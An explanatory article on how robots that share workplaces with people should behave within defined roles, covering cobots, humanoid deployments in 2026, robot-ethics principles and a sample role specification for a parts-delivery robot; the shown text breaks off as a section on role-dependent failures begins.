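# Role-appropriate behaviour and ethical standards for robots working alongside humans

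## Basic ideas about robots that share a workplace with people

A robot is a programmable machine that moves itself or handles objects with some autonomy, meaning that it carries out at least part of a task set by a person without anyone steering each movement. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, sorts robots by what people use them for. Industrial robots do automated work in manufacturing, such as welding car bodies or stacking boxes on pallets, and are typically a single arm on a fixed base. Service robots do useful work for people in places like homes, hospitals and shops. One example is a cart that drives itself from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards.

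The word "humanoid" describes a robot's shape, not its use. A humanoid has a torso and two arms arranged roughly like a person's, and usually two legs, though some have a wheeled base instead. The same humanoid would be an industrial robot in a car plant and a service robot behind a hotel desk.

Robots of all these kinds increasingly work in the same rooms as people. This raises questions that older factories could mostly ignore, such as how a robot should behave around the people it works with and who is accountable when it behaves badly. Various organisations have published mostly voluntary principles, guides and technical standards for designing and using robots ethically.

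### From fenced cells to shared space

For decades industrial robots mostly worked apart from people. A factory arm is fast and strong, and the older kind cannot sense people, so it runs through a stored sequence of movements even if someone is in the way. Factories therefore put the arm in a cell, a fenced area with a gate that stops the machine when someone opens it. This is crude, but it works well as long as everybody stays outside. Sometimes people have to go in, for instance to free a jammed motor, and the arm may swing as soon as the jam gives way. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national records of fatal work injuries and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015.

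Fences also take up floor space, and a robot behind one cannot hand anything to a worker. In the mid-1990s General Motors was looking for robots safe enough to work with people, and in 1996 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, two professors at Northwestern University, invented what a colleague named the "cobot", for collaborative robot. The first cobots had no driving power of their own. The worker pushed the load and the machine only steered it. Later cobots had motors, so designers made them safe with light materials, rounded edges, caps on speed and force, or sensors and software that stop the arm when a person comes close.

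The Federation distinguishes four levels of sharing a workspace. In coexistence, robot and worker stand near each other without a fence, but each keeps to a separate area. In sequential collaboration, they use the same area and work on the same part, one after the other. In cooperation, both work on the part at once, with both in motion. In responsive collaboration, the robot also adjusts to the worker's movements as they happen. Most factories that use cobots have not gone beyond sequential collaboration.

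"Cobot" is a sales term. An arm that sorts foam chips beside a worker is probably harmless, but the same arm would be dangerous with a blade in its gripper, so the label is of little use to a safety engineer. The 2025 safety standards therefore use the term "collaborative application" for an installation that includes tasks in which a robot and a person share a workspace.

### Humanoids in late 2026

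Humanoids get most of the publicity, but few of them do real-world work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates from the market research firm IDC. Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025. About 70% of the 2026 machines went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect data. Around 30%, or roughly 7,500, went into real-world work, up from about 16% the year before.

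TechNode (2026) reports very different figures for the same half-year, with about 19,100 robots shipped and more than 70% of them for industrial and commercial use. Part of the gap may come from labelling, since a robot that dances at a trade fair could be "commercial" in one count and an exhibit in the other. IDC's split is more useful here because it separates robots that do a job from robots on show.

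A factory usually wouldn't want a humanoid for a job that never changes. A purpose-built welding line, for example, is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The case for humanoids is that factories, warehouses and tools already fit the human body, so the owner need not rebuild anything, and new software can switch the robot to a different task.

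In practice the tasks are narrow, mostly picking something up and putting it somewhere else. Digit, a two-legged humanoid from the American firm Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots from Figure AI spent 11 months loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Sellers adds that each deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and 100,000 bins is a small volume for a large distribution centre. A newer Figure model arrived at the BMW plant in June 2026 to sort mixed components onto carts, and BMW is testing a wheeled humanoid, Aeon, in Leipzig. Vedomosti describes most such factory work as test projects.

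Speed is one reason. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing maker that has installed 15 humanoids at 15 workstations. They succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The research firm Gartner, which Sellers cites, expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in full production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

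Nobody seems to have published an industry-wide count of how many humanoid robots still work behind barriers. The best evidence comes from Agility, whose Digit is one of the most established commercial humanoids, with more than 65,000 hours logged at nine customer sites. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), every Digit before the newest model had to operate behind physical safety barriers. Agility unveiled the newest model, Digit 5, in September 2026 and designed it to work near people without barriers. Customers do not have it yet, so the Digits they use still work behind barriers. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of that year for general sale.

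Much of the difficulty of sharing a workplace with humanoid robots comes from their legs. Cutting the power is a sensible response when an ordinary factory arm malfunctions, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on whoever is next to it. One such robot, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg. In its account of a Chicago trade show, Mint reports that humanoid makers know of no one their robots have seriously hurt or killed. This is encouraging but weak evidence about safety in shared spaces, because few humanoids have worked in them. An international panel expects to publish a safety standard on the stability problem by mid-2028.

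The law can also require fences between robots and workers. South Korean safety rules required companies to keep industrial robots inside fences, which made it impossible to try humanoids among workers (Seo, 2026, *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려…반복 자동화 넘어 ‘M.AX 혁신’ 신호탄*). On 13 October 2026 the government granted an exemption for 20 robots. Capital's *Coreea de Sud dă undă verde roboților umanoizi în fabrici* lists their jobs at four host companies: cleaning components for chip packaging, positioning car body parts, stacking scaffold supports in a shipyard, and moving packaging for chilled goods. Extra safety conditions apply, and the trial does not allow other manufacturers to remove their fences. South Korea has a large robot industry, so its need for a special exemption for 20 machines suggests that the use of humanoids among workers is still at an early stage.

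### A robot that hurts nobody and still gets it wrong

Much of what makes a robot work well or badly in a shared space doesn't depend on whether it has legs. An invented but ordinary example is a wheeled robot with one arm that brings parts to assembly workers in a factory and hands them over. Its arm moves at 0.5 metres per second near people. It reacts to a person in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

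A factory gives a robot a role, meaning a set of tasks, permissions, limits and relations to people. For example, the robot may drive along the aisles and deliver parts to the benches, but it may not take a tool out of anyone's hand. Role-appropriate behaviour is conduct that fits the role, including leaving to people what the role reserves for them.

The people around the robot include operators and bystanders. An operator runs, supervises or works directly with the robot, as the assembly workers and the technician who sets its routes do. A bystander is nearby but has no part in its task, such as an electrician who has come to fix a light. Operators can learn how the robot behaves over weeks, while the electrician may have had no training and may never have seen it before.

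Suppose a worker is holding a bracket in place with her left hand and driving a screw into it with her right when the robot brings the next tray of parts. The only free spot on the bench is on her far side, so the robot reaches across in front of her, sets the tray down and withdraws its arm. If the reach is a metre each way, the arm is in front of her for about four seconds. She leans back, loses sight of the screw and has to start it again. The robot has delivered the parts on time and without touching her, but it has interrupted her work.

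A human colleague who did this would get a sharp look. People on an assembly line wait until the other person's hands are free, or walk around them. Doing so is a social norm, a rule of conduct for a given situation that people follow largely because others expect them to. Probably nobody in the factory has written it down, which is one reason the robot's programmers could miss it.

### Safe, ethical and fitting

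It is tempting to say that the robot was "unsafe" or "unethical", and neither word is quite right. Discussions of robots at work often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the robot physically safe? Could it hit, crush, cut or trap someone?
- Do its makers and the employers who use it act ethically, for instance in the data they collect with it and in what they do to people's jobs?
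- Does its conduct fit its role?

In the scene at the bench, the robot arm's conduct was wrong for a machine whose role is to help people assemble things, even though it injured no one and the employer may have done nothing unethical.

A robot can be safe and keep to its role while its use still raises an ethical question. Vedomosti describes a plant that Hyundai opened in Singapore in 2023, where four-legged robots followed workers around and recorded the results of their work. Software compared the recordings with a reference and raised an alarm if somebody had made a mistake. Such a robot may be safe to stand beside, and inspection is the role the company gave it. Whether an employer should check on its staff in this way is a separate question about the employer, which making the robot safer would not settle. A robot can also fail on physical safety alone. For example, a humanoid might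 carry bins as its role requires, for a company that has consulted its workers and treats them well, but topple onto someone when a knee joint fails.

The questions also require different evidence. An engineer can measure speed, force and stopping distance. Judging the employer requires looking at decisions people made, often long before the robot arrived. Judging whether conduct fits a role requires knowing the job and what the people doing it expect of each other. Research has so far favoured what engineers can measure. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with fewer on social and ethical matters.

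Still, the answer to one question can change the answer to another, and bad manners in a robot can become a physical hazard. The parts robot takes 0.4 seconds to detect a person and stop, and its arm travels about 12.5 centimetres in that time if it brakes evenly. If the worker doesn't see the arm coming and flinches, her hand could jerk away at 2 metres per second. It would then travel 80 centimetres in the same 0.4 seconds, more than six times as far as the arm, and could hit the arm, the bench or a colleague while still holding the screwdriver. Avoiding startling her would reduce this risk much more than slowing the arm further.

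Irritation reduces safety more gradually. A worker whom the robot interrupts ten times a shift may stop looking up when it beeps, start shoving the arm aside, or walk through its path assuming it will stop. Some safeguards depend on her attention. Digit 5, for example, uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to alert people when it is about to move, but these don't protect someone who has learned to ignore them.

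This argument is based on how people and safeguards work rather than on measurements, so it doesn't establish how often this happens on real factory floors. It is consistent with Sárosi's review, which reports that users' trust and their sense of being safe also affect safety. To avoid the problem, the parts robot need only wait at the end of the bench for a few seconds, until the worker has driven her screw and put the bracket down.

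## Why ethical standards are proposed and who must meet them

Most ethical standards for robots are voluntary, so a company that ignores one usually breaks no law. The argument for having them anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots at work can harm people in ways that physical safety rules miss.
2. People can foresee those harms and reduce them by design.
3. Whoever can reduce the harms owes it to the people exposed to do so.

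If all three premises are true, the companies that make and use robots have duties beyond preventing a robot from hitting anyone. Publishing a standard puts those duties in writing, so that each engineer doesn't have to work them out alone.

### Do the premises hold?

*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, a 2014 conference paper by Riek and Howard, gives examples of harms other than collisions. Patients grow attached to a therapy robot and suffer when researchers take it away at the end of the project. A robot that helps someone bathe may have its camera on. A person may confide in a robot without knowing that someone in the next room is operating it. Operators who supervise an automatic machine for months can lose the skill they need when it hands control back to them.

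Most of these examples come from care and therapy, and Riek and Howard offer them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such harms are in factories. But the premise only requires that some occur at work. Loss of skill is an obvious candidate, and so is the kind of surveillance that Hyundai's inspection robots made possible in Singapore. People also get attached to robots at work. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, mention how intensely soldiers are affected when they see bomb-detecting robots destroyed. The paper also asks whether a robot serves the interests of the person in front of it or of whoever bought it. Assembly workers, for example, might think of the parts robot as their helper while its camera sends video to a manager.

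Some of these harms could count as safety problems, which a safety engineer would catch if the robot's task were described broadly enough. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that what counts as safe depends on how people define the task. A parts robot that reaches across a busy worker has succeeded if its task is "put the tray on the bench", but failed if its task is "keep her supplied without disturbing her". Somebody still has to choose the description, and measuring the arm's speed and force won't help with that.

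Setting standards before harm occurs is easier to defend for some harms than for others. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson helped write a British set of principles for robotics in 2010. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) writes that the group correctly predicted that people would have trouble finding out who was responsible for a stray robot. Drones later made this a real problem, and some countries responded with mandatory licences. Many remedies are also cheap, such as a light that shows what the robot is doing, or regular practice for operators who may have to take over.

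Slow effects are harder to predict. Arnold and Scheutz note that much of the research consists of short encounters between one person and one robot, which can't show how working beside a robot for years affects a team. It would be unfair to blame a designer for a harm that nobody could have predicted, but it is fair to expect the designer to make some effort to look for such harms, including after the robot has started work. "By design" is also too narrow, because even if a designer limits what the camera stores, the employer decides whether to use the recordings to discipline people.

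The premise about duty is the one I would expect an employer to dispute, -

 and with some reason, because being able to reduce a harm doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. The worker at the bench could reduce the interruption too, by leaning back sooner. Bryson's answer is that "authorship yields responsibility": the people who make and own a machine chose what it would be like. They also profit from it, while the workers usually had no say. Riek and Howard make a related point about robots in sales. A customer who can get the service only through a robot hasn't meaningfully consented to it, so the burden of managing the risk moves to the people who built it. An employee who would have to resign to avoid the parts robot is in much the same position.

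The duty has limits, since nobody has to give up a year's production to spare someone four seconds of irritation. It also falls on different people according to what they control. The manufacturer decides whether the robot can detect that a worker's hands are busy, and the firm that installs it decides which side it approaches the bench from. The employer sets the delivery schedule, and if that leaves the robot no time to wait, good design by the manufacturer and installer won't help.

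### Rules for robots and rules for people

The best-known rules in robot ethics are addressed to the robot. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced three laws in a short story in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

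In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) explain why engineers cannot use Asimov's laws. A robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand orders. Asimov's plots depend on loopholes in the laws. Taken literally, the first law would make the parts robot abandon its trays whenever an electrician climbed a shaky ladder, and the second would make it go to the car park if any visitor told it to. The main objection is that the laws treat the robot as a person, when a law can bind only the people who design and use it.

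Boden and colleagues belonged to a group that two UK research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together in September 2010. The group wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, and published them online in 2011 as the Principles of Robotics. Bryson describes the first three as corrections of Asimov:

| Asimov's law | Bryson's objection | The principle in its place |
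|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people | A robot is not a responsible party | People should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm, except for national security |
| Obey people | Obedience implies moral agency | People are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with law and rights, including privacy |
| Protect yourself | A robot has no self | Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure |

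The other two principles have no counterpart in Asimov. One is that designers should not use a robot's appearance of feeling or intention to exploit vulnerable people, and that anyone dealing with a robot should be able to find out what it really is. The other is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but requires none for dogs, and Boden and colleagues thought robots should be treated like cars. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, though the designer and user could still share the blame for an accident.

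Riek and Howard's code is for the human-robot interaction profession, in which they include product managers and marketers as well as engineers. They complain that Asimov has so dominated discussion that people overlook everyday problems. Their "prime directive" is respect for persons, and they expect a robot, as far as feasible, to behave at least as respectfully as a human would in its place. By that standard, an employer who would tell off a person for reaching across a colleague can't excuse a robot for doing the same.

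The directive covers 15 principles, many of them practical. Robots should behave predictably, show their status in real time and have an obvious off switch. Investigators should be able to reconstruct a robot's decisions after a dispute. Designers should use a humanoid shape only as far as the job needs it. The weakness is that five of the 15 apply only so far as "reasonable design objectives" allow or require. Riek and Howard don't settle who judges what is reasonable, so a manufacturer in a hurry could avoid much of what those five ask for by calling it unreasonable.

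### Can a robot hold a role?

Calling robots tools may seem too quick. The parts robot does a share of the work, and people who share work often share responsibility for it. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, offers a fuller argument, which begins with what it takes for people to act together. One of his examples is two men lifting a piano onto a truck. They perform a joint action if they meet five conditions:

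1. Each man lifts his end intentionally.
2. Each lifts if and only if he believes that the other has lifted, is lifting or will lift.
3. Both have the same end, a piano on the truck, and lift in order to achieve it.
4. Both correctly believe, and believe of each other, that each is doing his part.
5. They hold the same kind of shared, correct belief about conditions 2 and 3.

Miller doesn't count a shared aim as collective if neither person's aim depends on the other's, as when two soldiers fire at a drone that either could destroy alone.

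If a robot takes one end of the piano, it can lift and adjust to its partner's movements, but in Miller's view it has no beliefs or intentions, only a function that somebody programmed into it. He calls the result a "joint doing". Getting the piano onto the truck achieves the man's goal and fulfils the robot's function. A handover at the assembly bench works the same way. The worker wants the tray in her hands, the robot's function is to put it there, and each depends on the other.

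Miller then distinguishes organisational from institutional roles. An organisational role is a regular part in a structure of joint work and has no inherent moral content. He allows that a robot might fill a simple one, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. An institutional role, such as doctor, teacher or police officer, carries rights and duties, and many of these are moral because the institution exists to provide something people need, like health or security. He thinks robots cannot occupy institutional roles.

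One of Miller's reasons is that people in institutions help to decide what the institution's goals mean as circumstances change, whereas a robot can only choose how to pursue goals that people gave it. Another is that a robot can't recognise a moral duty or act for its sake. It can comply with a rule against killing, but not because killing is wrong. A manager also has authority over an employee, who can justify what she did or admit that she shouldn't have done it, but has only control over a robot. Miller concludes that only the people who design, operate and own robots can be accountable for what the robots do.

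The role a factory assigns to its parts robot is organisational in this sense, so the robot can have a role without having duties. A human materials handler who sees a colleague bleeding ought to help her, even though this is outside the job description. If the robot drives past her, whoever failed to plan for such an emergency is at fault.

Much of Miller's argument depends on definitions he openly stipulates, and he limits his claims to existing robots and their near successors. Someone who thinks a machine could have beliefs will not accept his account of joint action. His doubts about programming moral rules are more useful to an engineer because they don't depend on what a mind is. Programmers have to replace a moral rule with something a sensor can detect, and Miller gives five reasons why the substitute will fail, mostly using examples from war.

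Miller's arguments against substitute rules apply fairly well to a factory. Suppose the programmer replaces "don't interrupt someone who is concentrating" with "don't approach while her hands are moving". The robot could then interrupt a worker who is studying a wiring diagram with her hands still, while a worker who wants a rest could keep it away by moving hers. If the next bench has run out of parts, how long the robot should wait depends on what is fair to both the worker who is concentrating and the one left idle, so nobody can write the rule about interruptions in isolation. An emergency elsewhere in the building may override it, and in a hospital the same principle would need a different rule. Miller concedes that substitutes can work where people already follow a known convention, such as driving on the left. Factories have many such conventions, including painted walkways, and a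 robot that mostly relies on them will have less trouble.

### Should robots have moral competence?

Other researchers think that robots working with people still need some grasp of norms. The psychologist Bertram Malle argues in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that human behaviour varies too much for programmers to script every response, so a robot that works with people must decide some things for itself. People can predict each other partly because they share norms, and a robot that knew those norms would predict people better and be easier to predict. A limited role makes learning norms more feasible, because a robot in a care home needs to learn how to behave there but not in a kindergarten.

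In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) divide moral competence into four parts: a system of norms with the language to discuss them, moral thought and feeling, moral decision and action, and moral communication. In *Learning How to Behave*, they argue that robots would have to learn many norms because nobody could program the whole network of norms in advance, and they judge that robots at the time had at best rudimentary competence.

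In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan adopt a four-level scale from the philosopher James Moor that makes the dispute easier to follow. A level 1 machine merely has ethical effects, like a kettle that can burn someone. A level 2 machine has good conduct built in, like a cash machine that dispenses the right amount without any concept of honesty. A level 3 machine represents ethical considerations explicitly and acts on its own assessment of them. Level 4 adds consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moral agents in the ordinary sense belong at level 4, because they can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what they do. Formosa and Ryan mostly leave that level aside and also use "artificial moral agent" for level 3 machines.

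Formosa and Ryan argue that some robots should reach level 3 because safety alone can't settle every case. A robot that only avoids causing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, won't rescue a person who is drowning. One person's safety can also conflict with another's, as when a triage robot has too little medicine for everyone, or with a different value, as when a patient refuses a drug. They want a machine to make these judgements only where leaving them to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

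In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the project of building machines that reason about ethics. They argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator still makes the decision. People have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as door sensors on lifts and guards on lawnmowers, or by restricting where they can be used. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get worse at making such decisions themselves. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), replying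 as machine ethicists, don't endorse every reason the critics attribute to their field, but they defend the value of the research.

Bryson objects that companies own robots and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. This is a good argument against level 4 machines, but it doesn't apply to simple level 3 machines, as Formosa and Ryan observe of similar worries. Miller's doubts about sensor-friendly substitutes do apply to such machines.

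The proposal to restrict the setting is difficult to apply in a shared workplace. Formosa and Ryan discuss a later version by Robbins, who suggests enclosing an AI system's task the way a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes. A fenced robot cell does this, but a collaborative application is meant to work without the fence.

Still, the critics have the stronger argument about most factory robots. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars, which may have to choose whom to hit before anyone can intervene. The parts robot can stop in 0.4 seconds and wait for a person to decide. A two-legged robot that loses its balance between two workers is a harder case, because stopping won't help and there is no time to ask, but a designer could decide in advance which way it should try to fall. It is unclear whether that would make it a level 2 or a level 3 machine, and Formosa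 and Ryan accept that the boundary is blurred.

### What the dispute changes in practice

Whichever side is right, people answer for the robot. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether an advanced machine might be partly responsible for what it does, but where that would leave a gap in responsibility, they suggest that regulators make the manufacturer or owner fully liable. They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for the dog without controlling its every move.

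The practical difference is how much judgement to delegate to the robot. Suppose two benches need parts at once. One worker has run out, and the other will run out in a minute but is in the middle of a delicate job. Managers who agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins would fix the order of deliveries beforehand and have the robot call a dispatcher about anything unusual, which takes some time and the dispatcher's attention. Managers who agree with Formosa and Ryan might let the robot weigh the two workers' needs if calling the dispatcher proved too slow. They would then have to test those judgements and keep records that show why the robot went to one bench first.

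Delegation may also change whom workers blame. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, and blame it, if it seems to have norms, a moral vocabulary and at least one further element, such as moral decision-making. A parts robot that apologises for a late delivery could draw complaints that should go to the manager who set the schedule. Bryson fears a similar problem on a larger scale if companies and governments present robots as responsible for people's decisions.

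### Is voluntary ethics just public relations?

A sceptic might say that companies and researchers publish ethical principles to look good and to keep regulators away, and could find plenty of support in the history of the Principles of Robotics. Bryson recalls that the exercise began because officials worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The government also wanted to draw media attention away from people who were spreading fear of robots. Alongside the five principles, the group published seven messages for roboticists, including a commitment to contact journalists whose reports contain errors. Riek and Howard also tell practitioners that attention to ethics will help their field win public acceptance.

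Public acceptance is a poor test of ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people accept phones that track their location, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable. A rule can be worthwhile even if its motive is self-interested, though, and some of the Principles went against the interests of the people involved. According to Bryson, the academics themselves added the ban on deceiving users and the statement that robots are not responsible parties, knowing that both would anger some of their colleagues. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers build robots able to defend themselves, which made its position stricter than existing law. The exception for national security, however, was a concession to the government.

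It is unclear how much effect the Principles had. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argues that they failed to endure because they were based on an inadequate understanding of what it means to be human. Bryson, who co-wrote the Principles and so may be inclined to see a resemblance, finds largely the same five ideas in the AI principles that 50 countries adopted in 2019 through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Their influence is clearer in BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, which incorporates them. Unlike the EU's Machinery Regulation, the Principles are not binding law. Bryson would like them to become law but admits she has not found a way to bring that about.

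The objection is therefore strongest against promises that outsiders can't check. Riek and Howard's first principle is that people's emotional needs "are always to be respected", and almost any company could claim to do that. The principle that someone must be identifiable as responsible for each robot is much harder to fake, because an electrician with a complaint about the parts robot can look for a name and telephone number on its side and check them by calling.

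## Defining the robot's role

Suppose the worker at the bench complains that the parts robot reached across her, and her manager replies that the robot's job is to deliver parts on time, which it did. Neither is unreasonable, but if nobody has written down how the robot should behave, the manager will probably win the argument because of rank.

A role specification, a short document that sets out the robot's role, gives people a better basis for settling disputes about its behaviour. Each line should be specific enough that two people who watched the same recording would agree on whether the robot followed it. "The robot is considerate" is too vague, but "The arm never passes between a worker and the part she is working on" meets this standard. If a worker complains that the arm did this, the recording can show that she is right.

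*Robotic role theory* (Blaurock, Čaić and colleagues, 2022) describes role theory, which social scientists developed for encounters between people. It distinguishes how someone acts in a role from what others expect of the role. According to the theory, an encounter goes well when the two match, which requires both sides to know what the other expects and to agree on what is appropriate. The worker and her manager disagree about what is appropriate. Blaurock and colleagues reviewed 149 studies of service robots and found none that used role theory, so the support for applying it to robots comes mostly from research on people. Even if Miller is right that robots hold no roles in the full sense, people still have to agree on what to expect from them.

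### Why a name isn't enough

The quickest way to define a role is to name it, and researchers have proposed plenty of names. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, started from the people and gave them five roles:

- A supervisor monitors the whole system and its goals, like the factory's production manager.
- An operator triggers the robot's actions and checks that it carries them out, like the dispatcher.
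- A mechanic changes the hardware or the physical set-up, like the maintenance technician.
- A peer takes part in the task, like the assembly worker.
- A bystander shares the space, probably without knowing what the robot can do, like the visiting electrician.

In its usual safety sense, "operator" has a broader meaning and covers roughly everyone on the list except the bystander. The list helps the team check that it has forgotten nobody, but it doesn't cover what happens between person and robot. For example, a team that knows a worker is a peer still doesn't know whether the robot may reach across her.

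Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, make much the same criticism. They split the peer role into a collaborator, who depends directly on the robot's actions, and a cooperator, who shares its overall goal but has a separate task. The assembly worker is a cooperator for most of the shift and a collaborator during a handover. They add eight types of robot task, such as transport, and rate the robot's autonomy separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They drop the mechanic role because they don't count repairing a robot as interacting with it. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing experiments, but a factory still has to decide who may move the arm by hand during a repair.

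Other classifications name the robot's role. *Problem Domains in HRI*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, applies Scholtz's five names to robots and adds two more. One of these, "information consumer", describes a person who uses information from a robot, so it isn't a robot's role. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) criticises the survey for transferring the names without discussion, and proposes asking instead how a robot relates to a given person. The parts robot works *for* the worker who is waiting for a tray, *with* her during the handover and *around* the electrician. This classification is the most useful for a shared workplace because it allows one robot to have several relations at once, but it doesn't cover whose interests come first when those relations conflict.

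Everyday names have gaps too:

- A "tool" has a user, but the parts robot also drives past people who aren't using it.
- "Co-worker" suggests an equal who will help out when needed. It is also ambiguous, since *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) uses it for the human, when person and robot do different tasks towards the same goal.
- "Assistant" leaves open whose assistant the robot is when two people want it.
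- "Supervisor" leaves out where the authority comes from. A robot that tells people what to do is passing on somebody's instructions, and workers need to know whose.

Even the terms for sharing a task are used inconsistently. In the International Federation of Robotics' scheme, "cooperation" means that robot and worker handle a part at the same time, whereas *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) uses it to mean that they do not. If a team writes "cooperative robot" in a contract, the supplier may understand the opposite of what the team meant.

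### What to write down

A usable specification needs seven entries. The first lists the robot's tasks and any related tasks that fall outside its role. People will assume that a robot with an arm can hold a bracket for them unless someone tells them otherwise.

The role also defines where and when the robot works. For some machines, these are also legal limits under the EU's Machinery Regulation. If the robot has an arm, the role needs to specify the arm's reach as well as the permitted floor area. The parts robot, for example, can stand in a permitted aisle and still reach into the space where someone is working.

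The third entry states who may instruct the robot, and on what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two to ten people give an AI agent conflicting instructions. The test assigns each person a level of authority, without which there would be no correct answer to check. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives a robot's language model a written description of the robot's skills, the place, the people present and the safety rules. Derner classes an instruction as unsafe if the speaker isn't entitled to give it, even if it breaks no other rule. The factory needs one exception, because anybody should be able to stop the robot.

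It is harder to specify what the robot may decide alone. An instruction such as "help out where needed" is unclear when two benches need help at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends turning such phrases into named resources, permitted operations and limits that a machine can enforce. The parts robot, for example, might be allowed to choose its path within the marked aisles and to wait up to two minutes for a worker's hands to be free.

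The robot refers all other important matters to a person, and the fifth entry should identify that person by job. The entry should also cover what happens if nobody answers, since otherwise nobody may deal with the problem.

The sixth entry is what the robot may record and say. Routine records can reveal as much as a camera, which is the more obvious risk. If the same person always works at bench 4, a log of how long the robot waits there roughly shows how fast she works.

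Finally, the specification has to cover interruptions, including who may restart the robot. Otherwise, if a worker stops the robot because her sleeve is caught, it could start again as soon as its sensors detect a clear path.

The full specification for the parts robot could look like this:

| Entry | Parts robot |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Brings trays of parts from the store to the assembly benches, sets them down or hands them over, and takes empty trays back. Does not assemble, hold work in place or take anything out of a person's hand. |
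| Space and times | Drives in the marked aisles and waits at the end of a bench. Reaches only over the bench's delivery edge, never between a worker and her work. Moves its arm at no more than 0.5 m/s near people. Works during the day shift only. |
| Who may instruct it | Anyone: stop. The worker at a bench: wait, come back later, wrong part. The dispatcher: order of deliveries. The technician: routes. The production manager: changes to this specification, after consulting the workers. |
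| What it decides alone | Its path within the aisles, when to slow down, where on the delivery edge to put the tray, and whether to wait, for up to two minutes. |
| What it hands to a person | To the dispatcher: longer waits, two benches that need parts at once, damaged parts. To the first-aider: a person lying on the floor. If nobody answers within a minute, it stays where it is and sounds a tone. |
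| What it records and says | Logs deliveries and stops by bench for 30 days, for fixing faults and never for appraising workers. Deletes camera images at once, except for the ten seconds before a collision. Signals only that it is arriving, waiting, handing over or in need of help. |
| When interrupted | Stops within 0.4 seconds if someone enters the arm's path, keeps hold of the tray and draws back when the way is clear. After a person stops it, stays still until the technician or the worker at that bench restarts it. In a fire alarm, pulls to the side of the aisle and parks. |

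By this specification, the robot was wrong to reach across the worker. It should have waited at the end of the bench and called the dispatcher after two minutes. The manager can still object that waiting makes deliveries late, but the argument is now about whether two minutes is the right limit, which is much easier to settle than whether the robot was rude.

### The same robot as a quality inspector

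Suppose the factory gives the robot a new role, in which it visits the benches to photograph finished assemblies and report missing screws. Its wheels, arm, camera, speed limit and stopping time stay the same.

| Conduct | As parts robot | As quality inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Studies a finished assembly closely | Wrong, since her work is none of its business | Right, once she has put it down |
| Keeps a photograph of the assembly | Wrong | Right, because she may want to dispute the result, but her face should not be in it |
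| Goes away when she tells it to | Right | Right once, but she should not be able to avoid inspection altogether |
| Does not report a missing screw | Acceptable, since nobody gave it that task | Wrong |
| Leaves to fetch parts for an idle bench | Right, if the dispatcher sends it | Wrong |
| Reaches between her and her work | Wrong | Wrong |

The biggest change is in who may instruct the robot. Inspectors generally aren't allowed to take orders from the people whose work they inspect, so the robot would now take instructions from the quality manager. The worker's position has also changed, and none of Scholtz's five role names fits it. She isn't supervising, operating or repairing the robot, she isn't its peer in the inspection, and she is hardly a bystander.

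Experiments also suggest that what counts as a failure depends on the role. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a different typical failure for each of three human roles.

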